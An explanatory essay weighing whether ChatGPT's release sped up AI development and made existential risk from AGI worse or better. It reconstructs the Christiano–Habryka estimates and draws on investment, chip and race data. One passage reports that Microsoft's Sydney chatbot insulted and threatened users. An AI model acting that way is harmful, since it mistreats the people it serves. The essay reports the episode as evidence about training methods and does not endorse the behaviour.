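# Where informed observers split on ChatGPT's net effect on AI safety

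## What happened in November 2022, and what does "net effect" mean?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in conversation. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. Within a few months it had tens of millions of users, and investors and rival companies were putting more money into AI. Governments also began to seriously discuss the dangers of AI, including the possibility that a future system might escape human control. Informed observers still disagree about whether the release made the world safer or less safe overall.

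### The launch

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Large language models like this one learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives them some ability to write, summarise and program. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), the GPT-3.5 models finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI then trained the model further for dialogue and made it free to use on a web page during what it called a "research preview". The company acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, could fail a question and then answer a slight rewording of it correctly, and sometimes complied with harmful requests.

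Software developers already had access to similar systems. Since mid-2020, OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model, through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Traffic in March 2021 was 4.5 billion words a day, from more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served (OpenAI, 2021). Developers could also try test versions of InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, for more than a year before OpenAI made it the default model on the API in January 2022. Later models were named "text-davinci", and the newest of these, text-davinci-003, came out in the same week as ChatGPT.

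The public response to ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's own staff. According to a press account excerpted on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days. The bank UBS put the number of users at 57 million by the end of December, a figure cited in ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), and at 100 million for January. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS numbers are outside estimates, though nobody doubts the scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

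### How safety research went into the product

The training that turned GPT-3.5 into a usable chatbot came out of research on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. GPT-3 had an obvious but mild alignment problem, because it continued text whether or not the continuation helped anyone. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gives an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get the theory of gravity or the Big Bang, as if the request were a line from a web page. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

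The method behind that change is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. For ChatGPT it had three stages. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, which the model learned to imitate. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would like. Finally, the chatbot produced replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot toward higher scores. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

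*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training, and OpenAI's explanation was that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Researchers usually separate alignment from *capabilities*, meaning what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Much of the argument about ChatGPT depends on that distinction, and this result complicates it. RLHF made the models less prone to invent facts, which counts as safety, and also far more useful to paying customers.

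### Safer against what?

"AI safety" covers risks of very different sizes. In definitions reproduced in *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch uses the term for the whole task of getting AI systems to avoid risks, with "existential safety" as an extreme special case. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms, at the other end of the range, are the damage that AI already does through fraud, discrimination or bad advice to vulnerable people. ChatGPT's release could easily have raised one kind of risk and lowered the other.

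Most of the dispute concerns existential risk from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A badly aligned AGI might act against human interests in ways that people could not correct, and even a well-behaved one could do great damage if someone misused it. If alignment is hard and takes many years to solve, the time left before AGI arrives matters. People in the field call their estimates of when AGI will arrive *timelines*, and say an event "shortens timelines" when it brings AGI closer.

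### The comparison behind a verdict

The net effect of ChatGPT's release on existential risk is the chance of catastrophe if OpenAI had not released it, minus the chance in the actual world. A positive result means the release made people safer. Nobody can observe the world without the release, known as the *counterfactual*, so every verdict rests on a judgement about what would have happened in it.

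The net effect can be positive even if the outlook is poor with or without ChatGPT. For example, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%. But he also called OpenAI a net-positive influence on existential risk, mainly because its products were helpful enough, and faulty enough, to give the public something concrete to discuss.

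A much more common mistake is to credit the release with whatever good came after it. In a 2023 profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, TIME judged that ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 had "proved him right, at least so far". People had adapted to the tools, and within months the American and British governments had announced AI initiatives and the G7 countries a plan to coordinate. All of that happened, but finding the net effect requires comparing it with what would have happened without the release. Suppose, using invented dates, that ChatGPT led legislators to act in 2023 and AGI arrives twelve years later, in 2035. Suppose also that without ChatGPT a rival's chatbot would have led them to act in 2024, and that the slower start would have delayed AGI until 2036. The legislators would have had twelve years either way, so the release gave them no extra time, even though it prompted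 good laws. They would have had two more years without the release if AGI had then arrived in 2038, and one year less if AGI had arrived in 2035 regardless.

The same reasoning applies to harms. Microsoft announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, as Hu reported, but some of that money would probably have arrived without ChatGPT. Microsoft was already backing OpenAI, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure computers. ChatGPT's net effect therefore includes only the money that would not otherwise have come, or the months by which it came sooner.

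ChatGPT's net effect is also a separate question from whether OpenAI deserves blame for releasing it. The losing bets in OpenAI's office suggest that the staff expected a modest experiment. A critic can accept that the decision looked reasonable in November 2022 and still conclude that it did harm.

### Three things people judge under one name

When two people argue about "ChatGPT", they may have different decisions in mind, and each decision needs its own counterfactual.

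The narrowest interpretation covers only the decision to open a free chat page to everyone at the end of November 2022. Without that release, GPT-3.5 would still have existed, developers would still have used it through the API, and OpenAI would still have been working on GPT-4, which it launched a few months later. The main difference would have been when the public, investors and rival companies noticed how good language models had become. Someone who thinks they would have noticed by the following spring anyway will find it hard to see the release as either a disaster or a triumph.

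Anyone who blames or thanks alignment researchers for the boom has to judge whether OpenAI could have made a chatbot fit for the public without RLHF research, which goes back to at least 2017. TIME credited RLHF with keeping ChatGPT from the toxicity that had ruined earlier chatbots, which would make the research close to a precondition for the product. But developers were already using text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained more simply, to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated samples of model output. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-003 was the one that used true RLHF. A chatbot built the older way might have been good enough to cause much the same stir.

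OpenAI's whole bet on large language models is a bigger question than the release of ChatGPT. Years before the release, the company decided to spend heavily on making these models larger, when few others would have. Without that decision, GPT-3 and everything built on it might not have appeared for years. The harms and benefits to weigh are therefore both larger. The bet may have brought AGI nearer by years, while the release alone might have done so by weeks or months, but the bet also produced the systems on which much alignment research now depends.

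These judgements can differ even within one person, who might consistently wish that OpenAI had never started building such models and also believe that, once GPT-3.5 existed, releasing it to the public was better than keeping it for paying developers. Critch praises the company's conduct in general, and when he explains why he values its public testimony, he compares OpenAI with both a less open version of itself and a world without it. His post is too general to be read as a verdict on one launch.

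### What goes into the account

The main harm is earlier AGI, because a famous product attracts money and talented people and shows other companies what is worth copying. Having more competitors is a separate harm. Each company has a reason to cut its safety testing short if it fears being overtaken, and more companies have to agree to any slowdown. The benefits are that more researchers took up safety work and had better systems to study, the public became aware of risks that had sounded like science fiction, and politicians at least started to act on those risks.

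These effects can't simply be added up, because they share causes. The excitement that drew investors also caused much of the worry among legislators, and a quieter release would have produced less investment and less worry. Some effects are hard to classify as good or bad for safety. Conversations with millions of users gave OpenAI feedback for training its models, which helped it both find dangerous behaviour and build a stronger product.

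### Who disagrees

Four groups of observers supply most of the verdicts.

- The leaders of AI companies mostly hold that society copes best when it meets new systems step by step, and Altman told TIME in May 2023 that "we can manage this", though his counterparts at rival companies have had more mixed feelings about ChatGPT.
- Pessimists of the MIRI school, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, expect AGI to be lethal unless people first solve alignment problems that are nowhere near solution, so they count lost time as a grave cost.
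- Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, and they tend to ask whether the release gave them better problems to work on and enough time to use them.
- Governance advocates look to laws, treaties and public institutions, and judge the release largely by whether it made good ones more likely.

These groupings are loose, and their members often disagree with one another. The governance advocates split publicly in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter received over 30,000 signatures, but some people who also work on AI policy criticised it angrily. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as a sign of an emerging conflict of identities between those most concerned about AI's existing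 social effects and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later.

The groups also share people and work. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, both alignment researchers, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the form of RLHF OpenAI built on with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Critch fits no group well. He used to work at MIRI and signed the pause letter, but he also regards bias and unemployment as part of the same problem as extinction, and in May 2023 he thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much.

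## How much did the release speed up AI development?

The case against ChatGPT's release begins with the claim that it sped up AI development, but few people have tried to estimate by how much. The most explicit attempt is an early 2023 argument between Paul Christiano, co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk. They were commenting on a post by Christiano about whether RLHF research had done good or harm. By the end, Christiano guessed that the release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano admitted that he hadn't thought about it much, and Habryka was very uncertain about several of his inputs, but they showed enough of their working for other people to redo the estimates.

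### Ten billion dollars

In his post, Christiano played down the commercial importance of RLHF. Habryka could not reconcile this with ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of new investment, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already brought in, by starting a contest between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, and he expected that much of the money would have come anyway.

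They were partly talking past each other, because Habryka meant investment in AI everywhere, much of it inside Google's own budget. When Christiano asked how large that total was, Habryka built it up in steps:

- Total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft.
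- That total varies by about 50% between years, depending on the market and on how well products do, which makes a swing of $100 billion to $250 billion.
- Products account for about half of the swing, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion is therefore 20% of the product-driven swing if the total is small, and 8% if it is large.

Habryka thought 8% to 20% was about right for the biggest AI product in years. He would not have found even 40% crazy, since a few products have most of the impact and the largest is easy to underestimate.

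The sums are correct, but Habryka started with the $10 billion rather than deriving it from the other figures. The swings show only that $10 billion isn't an absurdly large share of the whole. If he had used his 40% instead, ChatGPT would have been responsible for $20 billion to $50 billion, a tenth of all AI investment in either case.

Another commenter thought the total was too high and guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. At $900,000 per employee, including equipment, a single company investing $50 billion in AI would be paying for about 55,000 people, out of total workforces of 100,000 to 200,000 at each of the big technology firms. A lower total would strengthen Habryka's case, since the same $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

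### From dollars to weeks

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate of one to four weeks covered all the effects of the release, not only investment.

He didn't give a formula, but he named some factors that would matter, such as how fast investment was already growing and how quickly extra money stops helping. A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose AGI arrives when yearly investment reaches a certain level, and ChatGPT permanently raised investment by a fixed percentage. Investment then reaches each level ln(1 + *r*) / ln(*g*) years earlier, where *r* is the increase as a fraction and *g* is the factor by which investment grows each year. The table assumes investment doubles every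 year.

| Assumption | Effective increase | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion out of $500 billion | 2% | 1.5 weeks |
| $10 billion out of $200 billion | 5% | 3.7 weeks |
| The same out of $500 billion, each dollar counting as 3 | 6% | 4.4 weeks |
| The same out of $200 billion, each dollar counting as 5 | 25% | 17 weeks |

The top two rows come close to Christiano's range. The bottom two include Habryka's main adjustment. Most AI investment pays for applications, but he expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go directly into AGI research. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on that research, so he multiplied ChatGPT's money by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that the release had made the race between companies much worse, and arrived at an estimate of eight to sixteen weeks.

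The weighting affects the result more than anything else the two men disagreed about. With total investment of $200 billion, raising the weight from one to five increases the estimated speedup from less than four weeks to about seventeen. Habryka's full range for total investment changes the estimate only by a factor of 2.5. The growth rate, which neither of them specified, matters about as much as total investment. If investment grew by 30% a year instead of doubling, a 5% increase would speed up development by almost ten weeks.

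A weight of three looks easier to defend than a weight of five. Under Habryka's ten-to-one guess, five is right if all of ChatGPT's money went to AGI research and only a ninth of other AI money did, and three is right if about a quarter of the other money did. The research group Epoch AI has since found that the top frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, which supports the idea that the average AI dollar has little to do with AGI. But much of the money that ChatGPT attracted also went to serving customers, which lowers the weight.

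Both men suspected that other effects might matter more than the number of weeks. Christiano thought the arrival of more people in the field probably did. Apart from the lost time, Habryka worried most about having more companies at the frontier, because he considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing labs and expected regulation to be harder with both of them committed.

### Fundamentals or accidents

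The numbers reflected a disagreement about how technology develops. Christiano said that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, and that Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. He found Habryka's way of assigning causes implausible for other technologies too. Fundamentals presumably include the price of computing power, the state of research and the size of the market. If these set the pace, a famous product mostly changes when people notice what was already possible. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were much better than people realised, and that people would have found this out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

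He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit, writing that the causes had to share 100% of the variance, "not 100000%". Many other things had plausibly moved AI investment by billions of dollars, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the unexpected success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3. If each one got credit on the scale that Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain.

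Later in the exchange he took part of this back. Variance measures spread using squared differences, and the variances of independent causes must add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects need not add up to the total spread. Suppose that AI investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would produce that spread, because 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of those effects add up to $1,000 billion, but many of them cancel out, so the typical swing is a tenth of that. On Habryka's own figures, a $10 billion effect explains at most 1% of the variance in AI investment. He agreed that he had been thinking about the maths a bit wrongly as well.

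The objection therefore fails as arithmetic, but it still has some force because the causes on Christiano's list are not independent. Without GPT-3, there would have been no ChatGPT, and Microsoft would have had less reason to invest. Christiano's other complaint, which does not depend on variances, is about timing. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same $10 billion a few months later, ChatGPT brought that investment forward rather than adding to it. Christiano suggested estimating how much money was brought forward and by how long.

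The two also argued over whether OpenAI could have had the same success without RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. They disagreed about what to conclude from Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, though one flawed product is weak evidence for either view. Sydney was soon insulting and threatening users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its behavior as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Christiano replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, a fault he did not see even in older models trained without RLHF, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA. Habryka offered to bet that more training of the same kind would not fix it.

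### How a few months' lead passes through to AGI

In another online exchange in 2023, about whether a safety-minded AI company does more good than harm, two participants disagreed over how much an early product launch brings AGI forward. One argued that launching a product some months early brings AGI forward by at least that many months, because the effects compound: the launch attracts money, staff and demand for chips sooner, and AI then helps build better AI. The other doubted that an earlier product would necessarily mean an earlier AGI. In their view, launches and demonstrations that excite investors were almost certain to happen at some point before AGI, so bringing a set of them forward by three months should bring AGI forward by three months at most.

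This second participant also insisted on keeping GPT-4's release date fixed when imagining a world without ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. During those weeks, the companies already at the frontier had enough money to go at close to full speed even without ChatGPT. How much they would have lost without it depends on what drives investment. If investors respond to how impressive the best visible system is, the earlier launch changed little, because GPT-4 would have been just as impressive in March. If the limit is how long money and talent take to arrive once the excitement starts, the earlier launch could have brought development forward by nearly fifteen weeks. The participant guessed that the truth lies between the two, partly because revenue also attracts investment and depends on both time and quality.

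Fifteen weeks is therefore a natural upper limit on the effect of the release alone, provided that GPT-4 would have caused a similar stir. Christiano's range is well below that limit. The top of Habryka's is slightly above it, so his higher figures require either that the full fifteen weeks carried through to AGI or that ChatGPT had effects GPT-4 would not have had. His allowance for a much worse race relies on the second possibility. The limit would be lower if a rival would have launched its own chatbot before GPT-4.

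### The guess of three to seven years

A commenter on Andrew Critch's May 2023 post, which called OpenAI a net-positive influence, estimated that OpenAI had shortened the time left before AGI by three to seven years. Even the low end is about ten times Habryka's highest figure, but the two estimates measure different things.

Habryka and Christiano were asking what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter was asking what would have happened without the company's whole bet on language models, including its decisions to scale GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and to invest in RLHF. The commenter thought that few organisations could have made those decisions and that fewer would have. The two estimates are compatible, and Habryka himself thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

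The commenter's three to seven years is also an estimate of how much later someone else would have built a system like ChatGPT, not of how much later AGI would have arrived. Converting one delay into the other takes a further assumption, which the commenter explained with two deliberately extreme scenarios. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough, so OpenAI's bet did not bring it any closer, and it gave the world an early look at the technology. In the second, AGI depends on a series of discoveries that must be made in order. Making one of them years early brings forward everything after it, and other companies hurry to follow once they see that it works. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second scenario, and so counted more or less the full three to seven years as a delay to AGI.

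The estimate would be smaller for someone who gives computing power more weight. The commenter called it "just my eyeballing" and asked for better estimates. It is of very little use for judging the launch itself, which came years after OpenAI made that bet.

### Money and chips after 2022

The investment part of the argument can now be checked against several years of data. The clearest change is in sales by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, which ended too soon after ChatGPT's launch to show much effect from it. Revenue rose to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after.

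These figures make Habryka's $10 billion plausible. Nvidia's data centre customers spent $32.5 billion more in the first full year after the launch. If ChatGPT caused 31% of that increase, it accounts for $10 billion before counting salaries, buildings or other companies' chips. Christiano's initial reaction that the number was unreasonable looks wrong in hindsight, though his point about money moved forward in time still applies to all of it.

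Computing power also jumped. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It described 2023 as a surge, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip, that followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

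The normal growth rate before 2023 is harder to establish, because Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips have weaker coverage of earlier years and track Google's own chips only from 2023. The best available comparison is the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which Epoch AI found had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That average includes the surge, so the rate before ChatGPT was probably a little lower. Growth since 2024 therefore looks close to the old pace, and 2023 looks like a single large step up.

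Total spending by the big technology companies has grown less dramatically. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimated that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70% a year since GPT-4, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate, they would spend $770 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that spending was on track.

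Growth of 70% a year is less of a break with the past than it sounds, because these companies were spending heavily on data centres long before ChatGPT. The chart-sharing site Voronoi gives totals for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta of $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, or growth of about 32% a year. At that rate, the four would have spent about $373 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts their actual spending at $416 billion, up from $251 billion in 2024. The two sources define spending slightly differently (Voronoi has $224 billion for 2024), which could account for the whole gap between the trend and actual spending in 2025. On this rough comparison, the four companies were below their old trend in 2024 and only returned to it in 2025. Spending on the scale projected for 2026 would put them clearly above it.

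Two data points from a chart site are weak evidence of a trend, and the companies might not have kept up 32% annual growth without a new reason to build. Still, the comparison shows that the headline growth rate is a poor measure of ChatGPT's effect, because part of that growth made up for a slow stretch after 2020. What the companies bought changed more clearly after 2022 than how much they spent, and the Nvidia figures are better evidence of that change than the totals.

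### Training runs and capabilities

More chips bring AGI closer only if companies use them to build more capable systems. The computing power used to train the most notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 into the 2020s, a pace set long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent growth in chip sales. The length of software tasks that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and one trend line fits the years before and after ChatGPT's launch quite well. Progress may have been faster from 2024, when money raised in 2023 would have begun to reach finished models, but that could also be because companies were learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

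These smooth lines don't show that ChatGPT had no effect. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, being twelve weeks ahead means using about 38% more of it at any given date, and being two weeks ahead means using about 6% more. Individual models differ from the trend by much more than that, so the effect Habryka described could be real without being visible on the chart. A jump of several years would be much easier to see, since three years of growth at this rate multiplies compute by almost 70. The absence of such a jump is weak evidence against the largest estimates of the effect of OpenAI's bet, although a general trend in training compute can't show when somebody would have thought of spending it on language models.

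### How much of the surge belongs to ChatGPT?

Industry analysts often date the boom to ChatGPT's launch. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that quarterly spending on data centres and the capacity it bought both rose sharply after ChatGPT came out and "AI fever took hold". The timing fits, but GPT-4 followed only fifteen weeks later, so the effects of the two releases are hard to tell apart in annual or even quarterly data. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, also makes the effect harder to isolate, because a better chip raises the computing power sold even when customers spend no more.

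Later growth also needs an explanation other than the launch. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Paying customers, and investors who expected more of them, sustained that growth. They were responding to models much better than GPT-3.5, not to excitement from late 2022. This is roughly what Christiano's emphasis on fundamentals would predict. Habryka could reply that without ChatGPT the same growth would have started later, and so finished later.

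The surge in chip sales gives a way to compare the two estimates. If the capacity added each quarter had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 instead of sixfold, it would have ended the year at less than half its actual level. Reaching that level would have taken about fifty more weeks at the same growth rate, so the surge put chip supply about fifty weeks ahead. If AGI's arrival depended on chip supply alone, Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks would mean that the release caused between a sixth and a third of that lead, and Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would mean that it caused 2% to 8%.

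An estimate of a third is hard to defend because GPT-4 was so close behind and a new generation of chips was already on the way. Two per cent seems too low for the product that first made investors and executives pay attention. The release alone most plausibly sped up AI development by between a few weeks and two months. A much higher figure would require evidence that GPT-4 could not have started the same boom in March 2023.

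## Would the race have started without ChatGPT?

By late 2022 several companies were building large language models, and they were likely to compete over them in public sooner or later. That made some race close to inevitable, but it doesn't show that the race that began in December 2022, and drew in Google and Microsoft within ten weeks, would have happened at that time and in that form without ChatGPT. In many arguments about ChatGPT, people conflate these two claims.

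### What the rivals already had

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. LaMDA became famous that June, when a Google engineer said he believed it was sentient. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said this was an internal version of a chatbot. According to NDTV, he added that the technology was nowhere near sentience but Google was making a lot of progress.

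Other companies had chatbots. In September 2022 DeepMind, an AI lab that Google had bought in 2014, published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF to follow a set of rules and support its answers with search results. Two of LaMDA's developers had left Google to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public the same month. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August. In mid-November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took the demo down three days later because the model invented facts.

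The corporate rivalry was older. In a 2019 internal email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, and the "scale of their ambition". Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Google had been Microsoft's main AI competitor since buying DeepMind, according to People Matters. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, dates the start of the modern AI era to 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he says OpenAI's founders watched that match and wanted to be involved. OpenAI was founded three months before the match, so the match can't explain its founding, but he is right about how far back the rivalry goes.

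The most useful new evidence is an internal Microsoft email from April 2022, which GeekWire reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella compared the deal to IBM's early partnership with Microsoft on personal computers and worried that Microsoft would now play IBM's part. ChatGPT's launch seven months later may have improved OpenAI's terms or made the decision easier to defend, but it is hard to credit ChatGPT with an investment that Microsoft was already preparing.

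All this supports Christiano's view that people were bound to recognize what language models could do by the time GPT-4 came out, at the latest.

### Why it might not have happened

Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world for part of 2022, but Google did not turn it into a product. Google had reasons to wait, since a chatbot that answers questions might undercut the search advertising that brings in most of its revenue, and one that made things up would damage its reputation for finding reliable information.

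Pichai said at a conference in late 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). He said the system still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. A commenter on Critch's post had guessed about six months for Google and others. Pichai knew far more than the commenter, but he was explaining on stage why his company had come second, and a short estimate suited him. He was also estimating when the product would have been ready, and with no competitor in sight, Google could have kept polishing it after that.

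Public access was not enough to start a boom either. Anyone in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character.AI opened to the public more than two months before ChatGPT. Neither caused a panic at Google. A rival's chatbot would have had the same effect as ChatGPT only if it had been about as good and as generally useful, and in 2022 few companies knew how to build one.

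Habryka argued that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline, except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Sparrow shows that he was wrong about the number of labs, since DeepMind had RLHF working by September 2022. But it partly supports his broader claim, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the paper, had led OpenAI's early work on applying RLHF to language models before he moved to DeepMind. A handful of people carried the know-how between labs, and if they had worked on something else in 2018, it might have arrived considerably later.

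Christiano doubted that the absence of any one group would have mattered much. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have done "this or something else equally good". Christiano also thought that without RLHF, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was a commercial bottleneck. Their exchange concerns the years when RLHF was new. By November 2022 at least three companies could use it, so one person's change of heart would no longer have held it back.

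### Why OpenAI launched when it did

The most detailed account of the launch is a June 2026 Reuters story, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. Some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", and Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

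The journalist Karen Hao had already reported much the same sequence, with Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* in 2023 and then in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The accounts agree on the rumour, the sudden order and the timescale of a few weeks. But they rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to both Hao and Reuters, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in the Musk trial that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Zilis's remark fits a product put together in two weeks, but it fits equally well with staff who thought the launch too minor to mention to the board, so it is not evidence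 about the motive. The low bets on user numbers suggest that many staff did think the launch was minor.

Forum users proposed a stronger theory, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found it extremely impressive. One user gave this about a 30% chance. The reporting supports the rumour but not the claim about a demonstration. It also counts against the suggestion that OpenAI got the idea from Claude, because OpenAI was already working on an assistant and a chat interface, and the rumour changed only the release date.

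OpenAI's own alternative plan is a better guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT than guesses about Google. Without the rumour, OpenAI might well have launched a chatbot with GPT-4 about fifteen weeks later. Officials had only considered that plan, and the launch could have slipped, but the plan makes it rather implausible that nobody would have released a good chatbot until late 2023.

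The story also counts against the view that restraint by one company prevents a race. Anthropic trained Claude in early 2022 but kept it from the public, partly, according to *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), for fear of starting an AI race. OpenAI then hurried to launch first, though Anthropic's launch may not have been close. In the same forum discussion, another participant ranked a company's options by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it. Anthropic seems to have aimed for complete secrecy and ended up with a system that competitors heard about, but OpenAI still made the decision to release ChatGPT.

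### Google and Microsoft respond

Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?* repeats this account. Pichai has since confirmed that the pressure inside Google was intense at the time, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

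On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Google had told its AI teams in February to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, and that some employees had called the Bard announcement "rushed" and "botched". Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that this was only "the very first minute of a new game". GPT-4 and Claude came out on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later.

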